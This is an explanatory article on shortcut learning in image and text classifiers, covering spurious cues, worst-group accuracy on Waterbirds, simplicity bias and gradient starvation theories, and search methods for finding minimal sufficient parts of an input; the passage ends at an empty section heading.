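# Shortcut learning and partial use of evidence in classifiers: how to detect it, judge it and correct it

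## What it means for a classifier to use only part of the evidence

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, would give him a sum, and Hans would tap out the answer with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* that the horse was watching the questioner, who bent slightly forward after posing the problem and involuntarily jerked his head upward when the taps reached the right number. Hans got 89% of 56 trials right when he could see the questioner, but 2 out of 35 when large blinders blocked his view.

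A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a sound recording, to one class from a fixed list. It may name the class correctly most of the time while responding to only a few of the features that identify the class, or to something that isn't one of them. Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for both.

### How a classifier earns its score

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable values. A developer collects examples and labels each one with its class. During training, the network produces an answer for an example, a formula called the loss measures how far that answer is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the values slightly to reduce the average loss. The developer then measures accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a test set. The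 test set usually consists of examples picked at random from the same collection and held back from training.

The training loss measures only how far a classifier's answers are from the labels, so the classifier can come to rely on any property of the input that reduces the loss, not only features such as beaks or fur. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. The test set does little to narrow down these functions, because the held-back examples share whatever regularities the training examples happen to have.

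In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three do well on a test set with the same layout, so the score doesn't show which one the network learned. When the experimenters placed the shapes anywhere in the picture, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned location.

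A cue is a property of the input that carries information about the class, such as beak shape, fur texture or background. A feature is something the network computes internally and can use in its decision. A cue can be present in the input without becoming a feature. A core cue is part of what defines the class and still indicates the class when conditions change. A spurious cue correlates with the class in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails where its cue no longer correlates with the class. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, exposes this failure.

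### Birds on the wrong background

The standard test bed for studying this problem is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built from two existing photograph collections in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background and 5% on the other. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so that there are enough mismatched images to measure accuracy on them.

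Suppose a developer has 1,000 such photographs for testing, 500 of each class, and the background matches the bird in 95% of them. A classifier that uses only the background gets those 950 right and the other 50 wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. Its accuracy equals the share of photographs in which the background matches the bird, so if half the photographs were mismatched, it would fall to 50%, the same as random guessing.

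A second classifier uses only the bird. If the bird is clear enough to determine the class in 90% of photographs, whatever the class or background, and the classifier guesses on the rest, it also scores 95% on average. A third classifier uses the bird where it is clear enough and the background where it is not.

| Classifier | Test set with 5% mismatched | Mismatched photographs only | Use where half mismatch |
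|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Bird only, guessing when unclear | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Bird first, background when unclear | 99.5% | 90% | 95% |

The first two classifiers have only their score in common. A developer who selected for the highest score on the ordinary test set would choose the third, which uses a spurious cue, although the cue hurts its performance only on mismatched photographs.

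The middle column shows why researchers report worst-group accuracy. They group the test examples by class and spurious cue (here waterbird on water, waterbird on land, and so on), compute accuracy within each group, and take the lowest figure. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time, reached 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group, although it had classified every training photograph correctly. A network that used only the background would have scored about zero on that group, while one that used only the bird would have done about as well for a given class on either background. The real network fell between these two cases, as most classifiers probably do.

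The pattern also appears in text. The same team trained a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using MultiNLI, a dataset in which words like "never" and "nobody" are associated with contradiction. Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%. That gap calls for some caution because *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that MultiNLI, which its makers designed for another purpose, fails all three of the paper's requirements for a benchmark of this kind.

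### The formal version

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact definition. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and write y for the label. In terms of probabilities, their two conditions are:

- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
- in use, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

During training, then, the spurious part provides information about the label beyond what the core part provides, but in use it adds none. Shortcut learning means that the predictor relies on the spurious part. The unclear birds above are an example. For them, the core part leaves the odds at 50 to 50. The background shifts the odds to 95 to 5 in the training photographs, but doesn't change them when bird and background mismatch in half of all photographs.

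If every bird were perfectly identifiable from its image, the bird alone would determine the label. The background would add no information, even in training, so under a strict reading of the definition it would not count as spurious. Yet a network can still rely on the background, because it helps a network that has not learned to identify birds. The definition works best if "core" means the information the network manages to extract from the core cues, which may be much less than an ornithologist would extract.

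### Competing names

The literature uses several names for this, often loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy of the field, distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which is a model's use of that correlation. "Clever Hans behaviour" is another name for a shortcut. The taxonomy recommends reserving "confounder" for a common cause of two things, although many machine learning papers use the word for the shortcut cue itself. Bias is one possible origin of spurious correlations.

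The taxonomy also separates correlations by source. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so even a perfectly fair sample would contain that correlation. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, the correlation comes from how the pictures were collected. More careful collection can remove the correlation with the signature, but not the one with water.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey published in a journal in 2026, describes how neighbouring research fields are related. Domain generalization broadly aims to make models work on kinds of data they have not seen. Group robustness has the narrower aim of even performance across groups, such as the four in Waterbirds. Shortcut learning is reliance on spurious correlations, and one explanation for it is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first.

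The survey defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. The taxonomy, replying to an earlier version of the survey, objects that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. The objection seems right. If every waterbird in the training set stood on water and every landbird on land, the background would predict the label perfectly, and the developer would be worse off because there would be no mismatched examples to reveal the problem.

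The field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) identify three approaches, which define a shortcut as a feature that fails under distribution shift, has no causal link to the label, or can be broken by tiny deliberate changes to the input. Their own definition compares how strongly a model errs by following one property over another. They prove that whenever a core feature exists and a model is right sometimes but not always, some shortcut exists relative to that feature. Nearly every classifier has a shortcut under this definition, so in practice it is more useful to ask which shortcut a classifier uses and how much it depends on it.

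The causal test also has a drawback, because a correlation can be dependable without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other dependably although neither causes the other. In their literature review, they find that researchers seldom apply the causal definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, it will not generalize, a human would not use it, or it does harm. A correlation can be objectionable on one of these grounds but not another, and its relevance depends on what the classifier is for. If the task were to identify habitats, the lake would be the core cue and the duck the spurious one.

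### Too few cues and wrong cues

Two different faults hide behind the phrase "uses only part of the evidence".

A classifier can use too few cues, even if each one is legitimate. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, which standard image networks label as an elephant. Those networks depend heavily on texture and largely ignore overall shape. Texture is legitimate evidence, since skin is part of what an elephant looks like, but the networks classify as if texture alone defined an elephant. Li and colleagues mention the same mistake with unaltered pictures of a hairless cat, whose bare skin can be enough for a network to label it an elephant.

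A classifier can also use a wrong cue without neglecting any of the right ones. The third classifier in the table uses all the evidence from the bird, then relies on the background when that evidence is unclear. The background-only classifier both uses a wrong cue and neglects the right ones, as does a network that recognizes cows only by the grass around them.

The distinction between using only some of the valid cues and relying on a spurious one matters because the two faults need different corrections. Training a network to use shape as well as texture doesn't stop it from relying on the lake behind a duck, and it still won't learn shape if the only change is to remove the lakes. The faults also differ in how they affect trust. A network that relies on one valid cue may work well for years where that cue stays visible, so whether to distrust it for ignoring other cues depends on where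 it is used.

### Enough, used, needed

People who say that a network "goes by the background" may mean any of three things: that the background alone is enough to produce the decision; that the network uses the background, so changing it changes the output at least a little; or that the decision needs the background, so removing it changes the decision. People often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

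Pfungst tested all three on the horse. When he lowered his head a little without asking a question, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 tests, so the cue was enough by itself. When Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed still until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14, so the horse was using the movement in preference to the sum. The blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. Hans answered well in the same blinders whenever he managed to see past them, which controlled for the nuisance of wearing them.

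Studies of classifiers often rely on only one of these tests. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that labelled a lush hillside with no animals on it as a "herd of grazing sheep". The hillside was evidently enough to produce that label, but this does not show that the network ignores sheep when they are present.

One of the claims can be true while another is false. For example, a classifier might give a photograph of a gull at sea 3 points for the shape of the bill and 2 for the water.

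| Rule for answering "waterbird" | Is the water enough alone? | Does removing it change the score? | Does removing it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the points, answer yes from 2 upward | Yes | Yes, from 5 to 3 | No |
| Add the points, answer yes from 4 upward | No | Yes, from 5 to 3 | Yes |
| Take the larger number, answer yes from 2 upward | Yes | No, it stays at 3 | No |

Under the last rule, the water would decide the answer if the bird were covered, but it contributes nothing in this photograph. An investigator who covered the bird and got the same answer would learn that the classifier can answer from the water alone, but could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had done so for the original photograph.

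In real networks, a part of an image that is enough to produce a label when the rest is masked may not be enough when more of the image is visible. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, took a photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "ladybug" and found a small patch that produced the same label when every other pixel was masked (replaced with a neutral value). When they uncovered a few more pixels, the label changed to a young newt. It returned to "ladybug" when the whole photograph was visible.

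## Listing the cues and predicting which ones a network will use

An auditor can start by listing the cues in the data, before anyone trains a classifier. For bird photographs, these might include bill shape, plumage, background, time of year, camera and the photographer's signature. The auditor then needs to know how well each cue predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it from the input.

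Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, turn this into a procedure. Their first rating, utility, is the mutual information between a cue A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left once you know the cue. If half the birds in a collection are waterbirds, H(Y) is 1 bit. A background that matches the bird 95% of the time leaves 0.29 bits, so its utility is 0.71 bits.

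The second rating is detectability. The team trains a separate network to predict the cue from the input, then measures how much its predictions on held-out examples reveal about the cue's true value. If the class affects how the input looks, the network might predict the cue by identifying the class, so the team trains one network per class, using only that class's examples.

Their main example is a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which a classifier must sort into malignant and benign.

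| Cue | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

A network can partly detect skin colour, but in this collection skin colour does not help predict malignancy. Year and image height rate high on both detectability and predictiveness, probably because they are proxies for the camera or the clinic. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions beforehand, so the resized images must still have contained traces of their original format.

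Even a cue with a utility of 0.05, far below 0.71, can lower a classifier's performance if its link to the label changes. To measure the effect, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, trained classifiers with the mark at various levels of utility, and then reversed its link to the label in the test images. When the mark's utility matched that of the real cues, the classifier's AUC fell by about 0.2. (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks one class above the other; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) This is a worst case, since the mark was always visible and the reversal was complete.

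The same ratings work on other kinds of data. In medical notes, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex on two of three tasks that involved spotting stigmatizing language. A network that recognized the specialty could still treat groups unevenly, because the obstetrics patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive-care records, a missing temperature reading was one highly detectable candidate for predicting death.

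An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), checked the ratings against hundreds of trained models and found that the ratings reliably picked out nearly imperceptible artefacts. But they can't separate core cues from spurious ones, because a good diagnostic sign also scores high on both ratings. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to go through the list.

### Simplicity bias

A network may use only one of two cues even when each scores near the top on both ratings. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to show this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their simplest cue, one class lies to the left on a line and the other to the right, so a single cut separates them. In a "slab" cue, the classes alternate in bands along the line, so five bands need four cuts. The paper defines a cue's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a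 decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue.

One dataset had a single linear cue and 49 five-band slabs, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find which cues a trained network used, the team shuffled a cue's values at random across the test examples and left everything else in place. The shuffled cue keeps the same set of values but no longer carries information about the label. If accuracy on a two-class task falls to 50%, the network depends entirely on that cue. If neither accuracy nor the output scores change, the network doesn't use it.

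Shuffling the linear cue lowered the AUC to 0.5, while shuffling all the slabs together left it at 1.0 and the output scores almost unchanged. The result was the same with 249 slabs and one linear cue. The networks could learn slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the team removed the linear cue.

In another dataset, the simplest cue was a five-band slab and the rest had seven bands. The networks used only the five-band slab, a kind of cue they had ignored before. Whether a network uses a cue therefore depends on how complex it is relative to the other cues in the data, so an auditor has to compare them.

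The team also made images by stacking a handwritten digit and a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, the other a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy and relied on the digit alone, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when the team trained it on only the photographs. Both halves would score highly on utility and detectability, so those scores would be of little use in predicting that the photograph would have no effect.

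Networks can rely on a simple cue even when a more complex one is more accurate. When the linear cue was only 95% accurate and the seven-band slabs predicted the label perfectly, the networks still used only the linear cue and scored about 95% on ordinary test data. These datasets are artificial, with cleanly separated cues, and the paper's extension of the result to natural images is a conjecture.

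### Why learning stops at the first cue

Gradient starvation explains why a network ignores a cue it can learn. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term to describe how frequent cues slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed a more general theory.

For two classes, the usual loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the network's score in favour of the right answer. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the slope of this curve, whose size is 1/(1 + e^m). At the start, m is about 0 and the slope is 0.5, so every example pushes the network to learn every cue it contains. The weights for the simplest cue grow fastest, and m rises in all the examples that contain it. By the time m reaches 5, the slope is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The same slope scales the updates for the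 cues the network has not learned yet, so they get hardly any further training, even though they need more than the simple cue did.

Pezeshki and colleagues define the effect by the network's final response to each cue. Cue 1 starves cue 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

where s₁ is the strength of cue 1 in the data and z₂* is the response to cue 2 at the end of training. So making one cue stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. They prove that this happens whenever the two cues overlap in the same examples and the first is stronger. The proof covers very wide networks, whose behaviour during training is nearly linear in their weights.

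In one small experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When the clouds interlocked slightly, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted just enough for a straight line to separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several standard regularization methods and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

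Starvation depends on examples where the cues agree, so examples where they disagree should weaken it. A waterbird photographed on land has a large loss while the network relies on the background, so it keeps pushing the network towards the bird. The digit-and-photograph images include no such examples. Starvation can also be useful when the dominant cue stays reliable in deployment, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker patterns that are only noise.

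### Availability against predictivity

Starvation does not explain which cue the network learns first. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two influences on this. Predictivity is how often a cue indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use it.

They generate data in which they can set the two independently. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core cue. They draw each number from a bell curve centred on the label's side of zero, so that its sign gives the right label with a chosen probability. The input is then

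x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input, hence more available, without making it more accurate.

Some use of the shortcut is justified here because it carries information. The team therefore measures bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically best classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the core cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times larger, the network relied more on the shortcut, with a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had more bias.

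Linear networks showed relatively little of this bias. It became pronounced when the team added ReLU units, which are used in many image networks and pass positive values on but turn negative ones into zero. For wide two-layer networks, and with some approximations, the team proves that a linear network has no preference for the more available cue, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product a × μ. Here a is the cue's amplification and μ is the distance of its bell curve from zero. A core cue with 90% accuracy has a μ of 1.28, and a shortcut with 85% accuracy has a μ of 1.04. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core cue. That is a low threshold, although the formula predicts only which cue the network prefers, not how strongly.

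In images, a cue can be more available simply because it covers a larger area. The team drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues, and a ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less accurately. On images from Waterbirds, the network relied on the background more than the background's predictive accuracy justified. The network classified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately when the team enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took out the background's colour. An auditor can therefore suspect a cue that fills most of the frame, even if a smaller one predicts the label better.

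### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) try to measure availability in ordinary datasets. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns across the data that the network learns at different speeds. In the simplest case, the error remaining on pattern i after time t is proportional to e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, its error will have fallen to 1% of its starting value when the other's is still at 63%.

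For linear networks and data that falls into clusters, larger clusters provably produce larger eigenvalues. In a biased dataset the large clusters are the examples that contain the shortcut, so the network learns the shortcut first. The shortcut also keeps more influence after training. If all clusters have the same spread σ² and their centres lie at right angles to each other at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with share π of the data gets a weight of π/(σ² + π). With a spread of 1, a cluster holding 90% of the data gets 0.47 and one holding 10% gets 0.09. With a spread of 0.01, the weights are almost equal, at 0.99 and 0.91. The imbalance therefore depends on the spread within clusters as well as on their sizes.

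This conflicts in part with the starvation account, in which the cause is a loss that flattens out once the score is high. Pezeshki and colleagues propose a penalty on large scores to prevent that. Lim and colleagues show that in a linear network, as this penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared-error loss would give. That boundary still leans towards the larger clusters, so a flattening loss can't be the only cause.

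Their availability score measures how well a proposed labelling of the data aligns with the leading eigenfunctions. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they computed it from 500 training images with a pretrained ResNet-18. The shortcut labelling scored higher than the true one on both datasets. But they had found the shortcut labellings by inspecting a trained network's predictions on the test set. An auditor can therefore use the score to rank possible cues, but has to find those cues some other way.

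### What more data changes

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule leaves the label uncertain:

total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label given the rule

N is the number of training examples. On this account, a network ends up with the rule that has the smallest total. To use invented figures, suppose a background rule takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits per label, about as much as a cue with 95% accuracy leaves. A bird rule takes 2,200 bits and leaves 0.1. A third rule also uses fine details to work out which photographer took the picture and what that photographer usually shoots. It takes 8,200 bits and leaves 0.02.

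| Training examples | Background | Bird | Bird and photographer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **500** | 2,300 | 8,220 |
| 50,000 | 15,200 | **7,200** | 9,200 |
| 200,000 | 60,200 | 22,200 | **12,200** |

The background rule is shortest up to 10,000 examples, and the bird rule is shortest from there to 75,000. Beyond that, the network should start using the photographer, a spurious cue that was too complex to be worth using with fewer examples. Adding data therefore removes a simple shortcut at first but later introduces a complex one.

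Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits with two spurious cues, a colour and a small watermark from a bank of patterns. They estimated each rule's complexity from the number of examples a network needs to learn it. The dataset sizes at which the theory predicts a switch between cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which trained networks switched. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt change. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses separate cues, which is rarely true of natural images.

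The accounts make different predictions about what happens when a developer collects more data of the same kind. Only the proportions matter in the eigenfunction analysis, so ten times as many photographs with the same 5% of mismatches would change nothing. The compression account predicts that the extra photographs can make the network rely on the bird instead of the background. An auditor can test these predictions by training on a tenth of the data and then on all of it, shuffling the cues each time to see which one the network uses. If the simple cue is perfect, as with the digits in the stacked images, the compression account also predicts no change, because the photograph adds no information about the label once the digit is known.

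### Making a network use the photograph

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) got networks to use the photograph half of Shah's images without specifying which half to use. The method trains a small four-layer network and finds the strongest directions in each of its weight matrices, typically three. It then trains a new network from scratch on the same data and bars it from using those directions. Each round adds more directions to the barred list.

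In the early rounds, swapping the digits between the classes produced an error rate of nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced an error rate above 70%. Muon, an optimizer designed to make more use of weaker directions, failed, as did a version that treated all the weights as one long list instead of as matrices.

Exchanging the digits no longer affected the later networks much, but they made more errors on ordinary held-back images. They had switched from relying mostly on the digit to relying mostly on the photograph, which was the less accurate cue, and still did not use both well. The experiment confirmed that the photograph was learnable from the stacked images all along, and that the digit had kept networks from learning it. The method did not carry over directly to larger image networks.

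### Where a forecast can fail

Most of these theories describe very wide or linear networks, and the order in which networks prefer cues can change with the architecture. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained simple fully connected networks and small Transformers, the architecture behind language models, on cues encoded as strings of bits. Each cue depends on whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions is odd or even, and a longer string makes the cue less available. The Transformers did better with unreliable cues and worse with long ones. They also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

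The same study found that the prediction about more data can fail when training is short. With an 18-bit cue and 10,000 training steps, a Transformer reached 76% test accuracy from 8,000 examples. From 80,000 examples it reached only 50%, which is chance, and it did no better on the training examples. With 100,000 steps, it reached 100% from the larger set. The compression account describes a network trained to convergence, but a developer with a fixed budget may stop well before that.

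The optimizer also affects which cues a network uses. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, in *The Rich and the Simple*, found that Adam, the usual choice for many networks, is less prone to simplicity bias than plain gradient descent. Two otherwise identical networks can also come to use different cues because their random starting values differ.

Researchers don't agree on what "simple" means either. Paren lists definitions based on linear pieces, low frequencies, the number of parameters a network needs and how easily one can read a cue from an untrained network, and expects them to agree roughly outside specially built examples. But measures of simplicity bias can disagree on large networks. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. They divided each network's sensitivity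 to coarse image structure by its sensitivity to fine detail, so a higher ratio means a stronger simplicity bias. The ratio was 1.59 for a ResNet-50, 0.57 for the larger ResNet-101 and 3.18 for a Transformer. On an older measure, the ResNet-50 and the Transformer scored almost the same, at 0.31 and 0.32.

A forecast also covers only the cues on the list. Drenkow and colleagues could rate image height because the collection's records included it. They could have rated a ruler beside the lesion or a mark from a surgeon's pen only if someone had noticed it first.

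## Finding the parts of an input that are enough for the decision

An auditor can look for cues that nobody thought to list by masking most of an input and checking whether a trained classifier's decision stays the same. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) describes a network trained to recognize COVID-19 from more than 10,000 chest X-rays. An attribution map, which scores each part of an image by its estimated contribution to the output, highlighted a printed character in the corner of some X-rays. When Li's group kept the character and blurred the chest, the network still classified the image as COVID-19. Networks did much better on new X-rays after the group removed such characters from the data.

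A minimal sufficient set is a part of an input that yields the same decision when everything else is masked, and from which nothing can be dropped without changing that decision. Finding one exactly is impractical because the number of possible sets doubles with every extra pixel. The methods below all simplify the search, so the sets they find are only approximately minimal.

### Removing pixels one at a time

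In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) start from the whole image and work backwards. They call the result a sufficient input subset. The search tracks the network's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its original answer:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, and note the confidence each time.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least.
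3. Repeat until no pixels remain.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

Masking a pixel here means giving it the average value over all images. The team used this search on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 1,024 pixels, so one search takes about 525,000 runs of the network and 30 to 60 seconds. ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, has much larger photographs, and one search at 299 by 299 pixels would take about 4 billion runs.

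For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of masking each pixel from the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask. One backward pass through the network gives these estimates for all pixels. They mask the 100 pixels that seem to matter least, compute the gradient again, and repeat. This takes about 900 gradient computations per image, and a batch of 32 images takes one or two minutes. The last step checks the actual confidence, so the sets are always sufficient, but they may be larger than those from the slower search.

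### Searching over patches

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid and look for several sufficient sets in each image. Even 49 patches allow over 8 billion combinations of ten, so they use beam search, which keeps only the most promising combinations at each step. With a beam of 15, it works like this:

1. Take the 15 patches that score highest on an attribution map, each as a set of its own.
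2. Extend each set in 15 ways, each time adding one high-scoring patch that it lacks.
3. Run the network on all 225 candidates, with the rest of the image masked, and keep the 15 that give the highest confidence.
4. Repeat until a set reaches 90% of the confidence on the whole image.

Finding a set of ten patches takes about 2,000 runs of the network. The attribution map only suggests which patches to try, and the network's output determines which sets are kept. On a VGG network, an older design, 80% of ImageNet images had a sufficient set of at most ten patches, or about a fifth of the image. Adding patches in the order given by an attribution map, without a search, found such a set for only about 50% of images.

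### Splitting and recombining the image

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents ReX, a tool that needs only the network's outputs and no access to its gradients or internal layers.

1. ReX splits the image at random into four rectangles and tests every combination of them, masking the rest.
2. It gives each rectangle a "responsibility", which is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest minimal sufficient combination that contains it. If two rectangles produce the answer "bus" together but not separately, each gets 1/2. A rectangle that belongs to no such combination gets 0.
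3. It splits the responsible rectangles into four again and repeats the test. If two rectangles work only together, it leaves one visible while it splits the other.
4. It stops splitting when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility.
5. It repeats the whole process from 20 random starting splits and averages the results, which gives a ranking of all the pixels.
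6. It starts again from a fully masked image and adds pixels in order of rank until the network's top class is the original one.

Repeating the procedure matters because an unlucky first split can cut the object into four equally important quarters, which gives no information about where the evidence is. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough for the classifier to answer "bus", while the front tyre was enough only when combined with a small piece of the rear one.

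With a ResNet-50, the sets covered 3.3% of an ImageNet image on average. On VOC2012, where people had outlined the objects, 64% of the pixels in the sets fell inside the outlines. An auditor would want to check the other 36%, since some may belong to a spurious cue.

### When to stop

| Method | Unit | Stopping rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | One pixel | Confidence reaches a fixed level, such as 99% | 30–60 seconds per small image |
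| Gradient version | 100 pixels | Confidence reaches a fixed level, such as 90% | 1–2 minutes per 32 large images |
| Beam search | One of 49 patches | Confidence reaches 90% of its original level | About 2,000 runs for ten patches |
| ReX | Rectangles, then pixels | The original class comes first | About 6 seconds per large image |

The times come from different hardware, so they are only a rough guide. The stopping rules affect the results more. Suppose a network labels a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. Backward selection with a threshold of 99% can't use this photograph, because the confidence is below the threshold even for the whole image. Beam search stops at 0.41. ReX stops as soon as "ladybug" scores higher than every other class, which can happen at a much lower confidence when there are 1,000 classes.

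In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) object that a relative threshold, such as 90% of the original confidence, doesn't guarantee that the classifier keeps its original answer. A masked image could give "ladybug" 0.41 and some other class 0.50. This can't happen if the original confidence was above about 0.56, because 90% of that is more than half of the total probability.

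The top-class rule has the opposite weakness, because it can accept a set that reproduces very little of the original output. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph of a washbasin for which the network's confidence was 0.60 on the whole image but only 0.04 on the sufficient set, although "washbasin" was still the top class.

The effect of a fixed confidence threshold also depends on how a network's confidence relates to its accuracy. When Carter and colleagues rescaled a VGG16's confidence to match its accuracy more closely, without changing any of its answers, the number of CIFAR-10 test images that reached 99% confidence fell from 9,048 to 23.

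### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10. They ranked the pixels of each test image by backward selection, kept the top 5% (about 51 pixels) and masked the rest. A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of the images correctly from these pixels, compared with 95.2% from the full images. The accuracy of the other two networks also fell by less than half a percentage point. All three were slightly more confident on average than on the full images.

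Four people who tried to classify 100 such images got 19.2% right, where guessing would get 10%. With half of the pixels visible, they got 68.2% right. The networks could evidently use patterns that people could not recognize. Those patterns may still be real evidence of the class, because 51 scattered pixels could carry information about plumage or fur that a human viewer cannot use.

The sets were also specific to one network. The ResNet18 scored 94.8% on these pixels, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting values, scored only 25.8% on them. A ResNet20 and a VGG16 scored 29.2% and 27.5%. An auditor who replaces a network with a retrained copy therefore can't assume that the old sufficient sets still apply, even if the accuracy is unchanged.

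On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence. The average ranged by class from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". In a picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mainly on the plate's outline and the table. In a picture of a giant panda, they included bamboo.

Where a sufficient set lies in an image depends partly on the search used to find it. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues' gradient search tended to find sufficient sets near the edges, while their slower pixel-by-pixel search found them in different places. With one network, even the pixel-by-pixel search favoured the bottom edge until the team broke ties between equally unimportant pixels at random. These results weaken the evidence that the ImageNet network relies heavily on backgrounds, which Carter and colleagues infer from the many sets near the borders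 of the image.

### Fifteen networks compared

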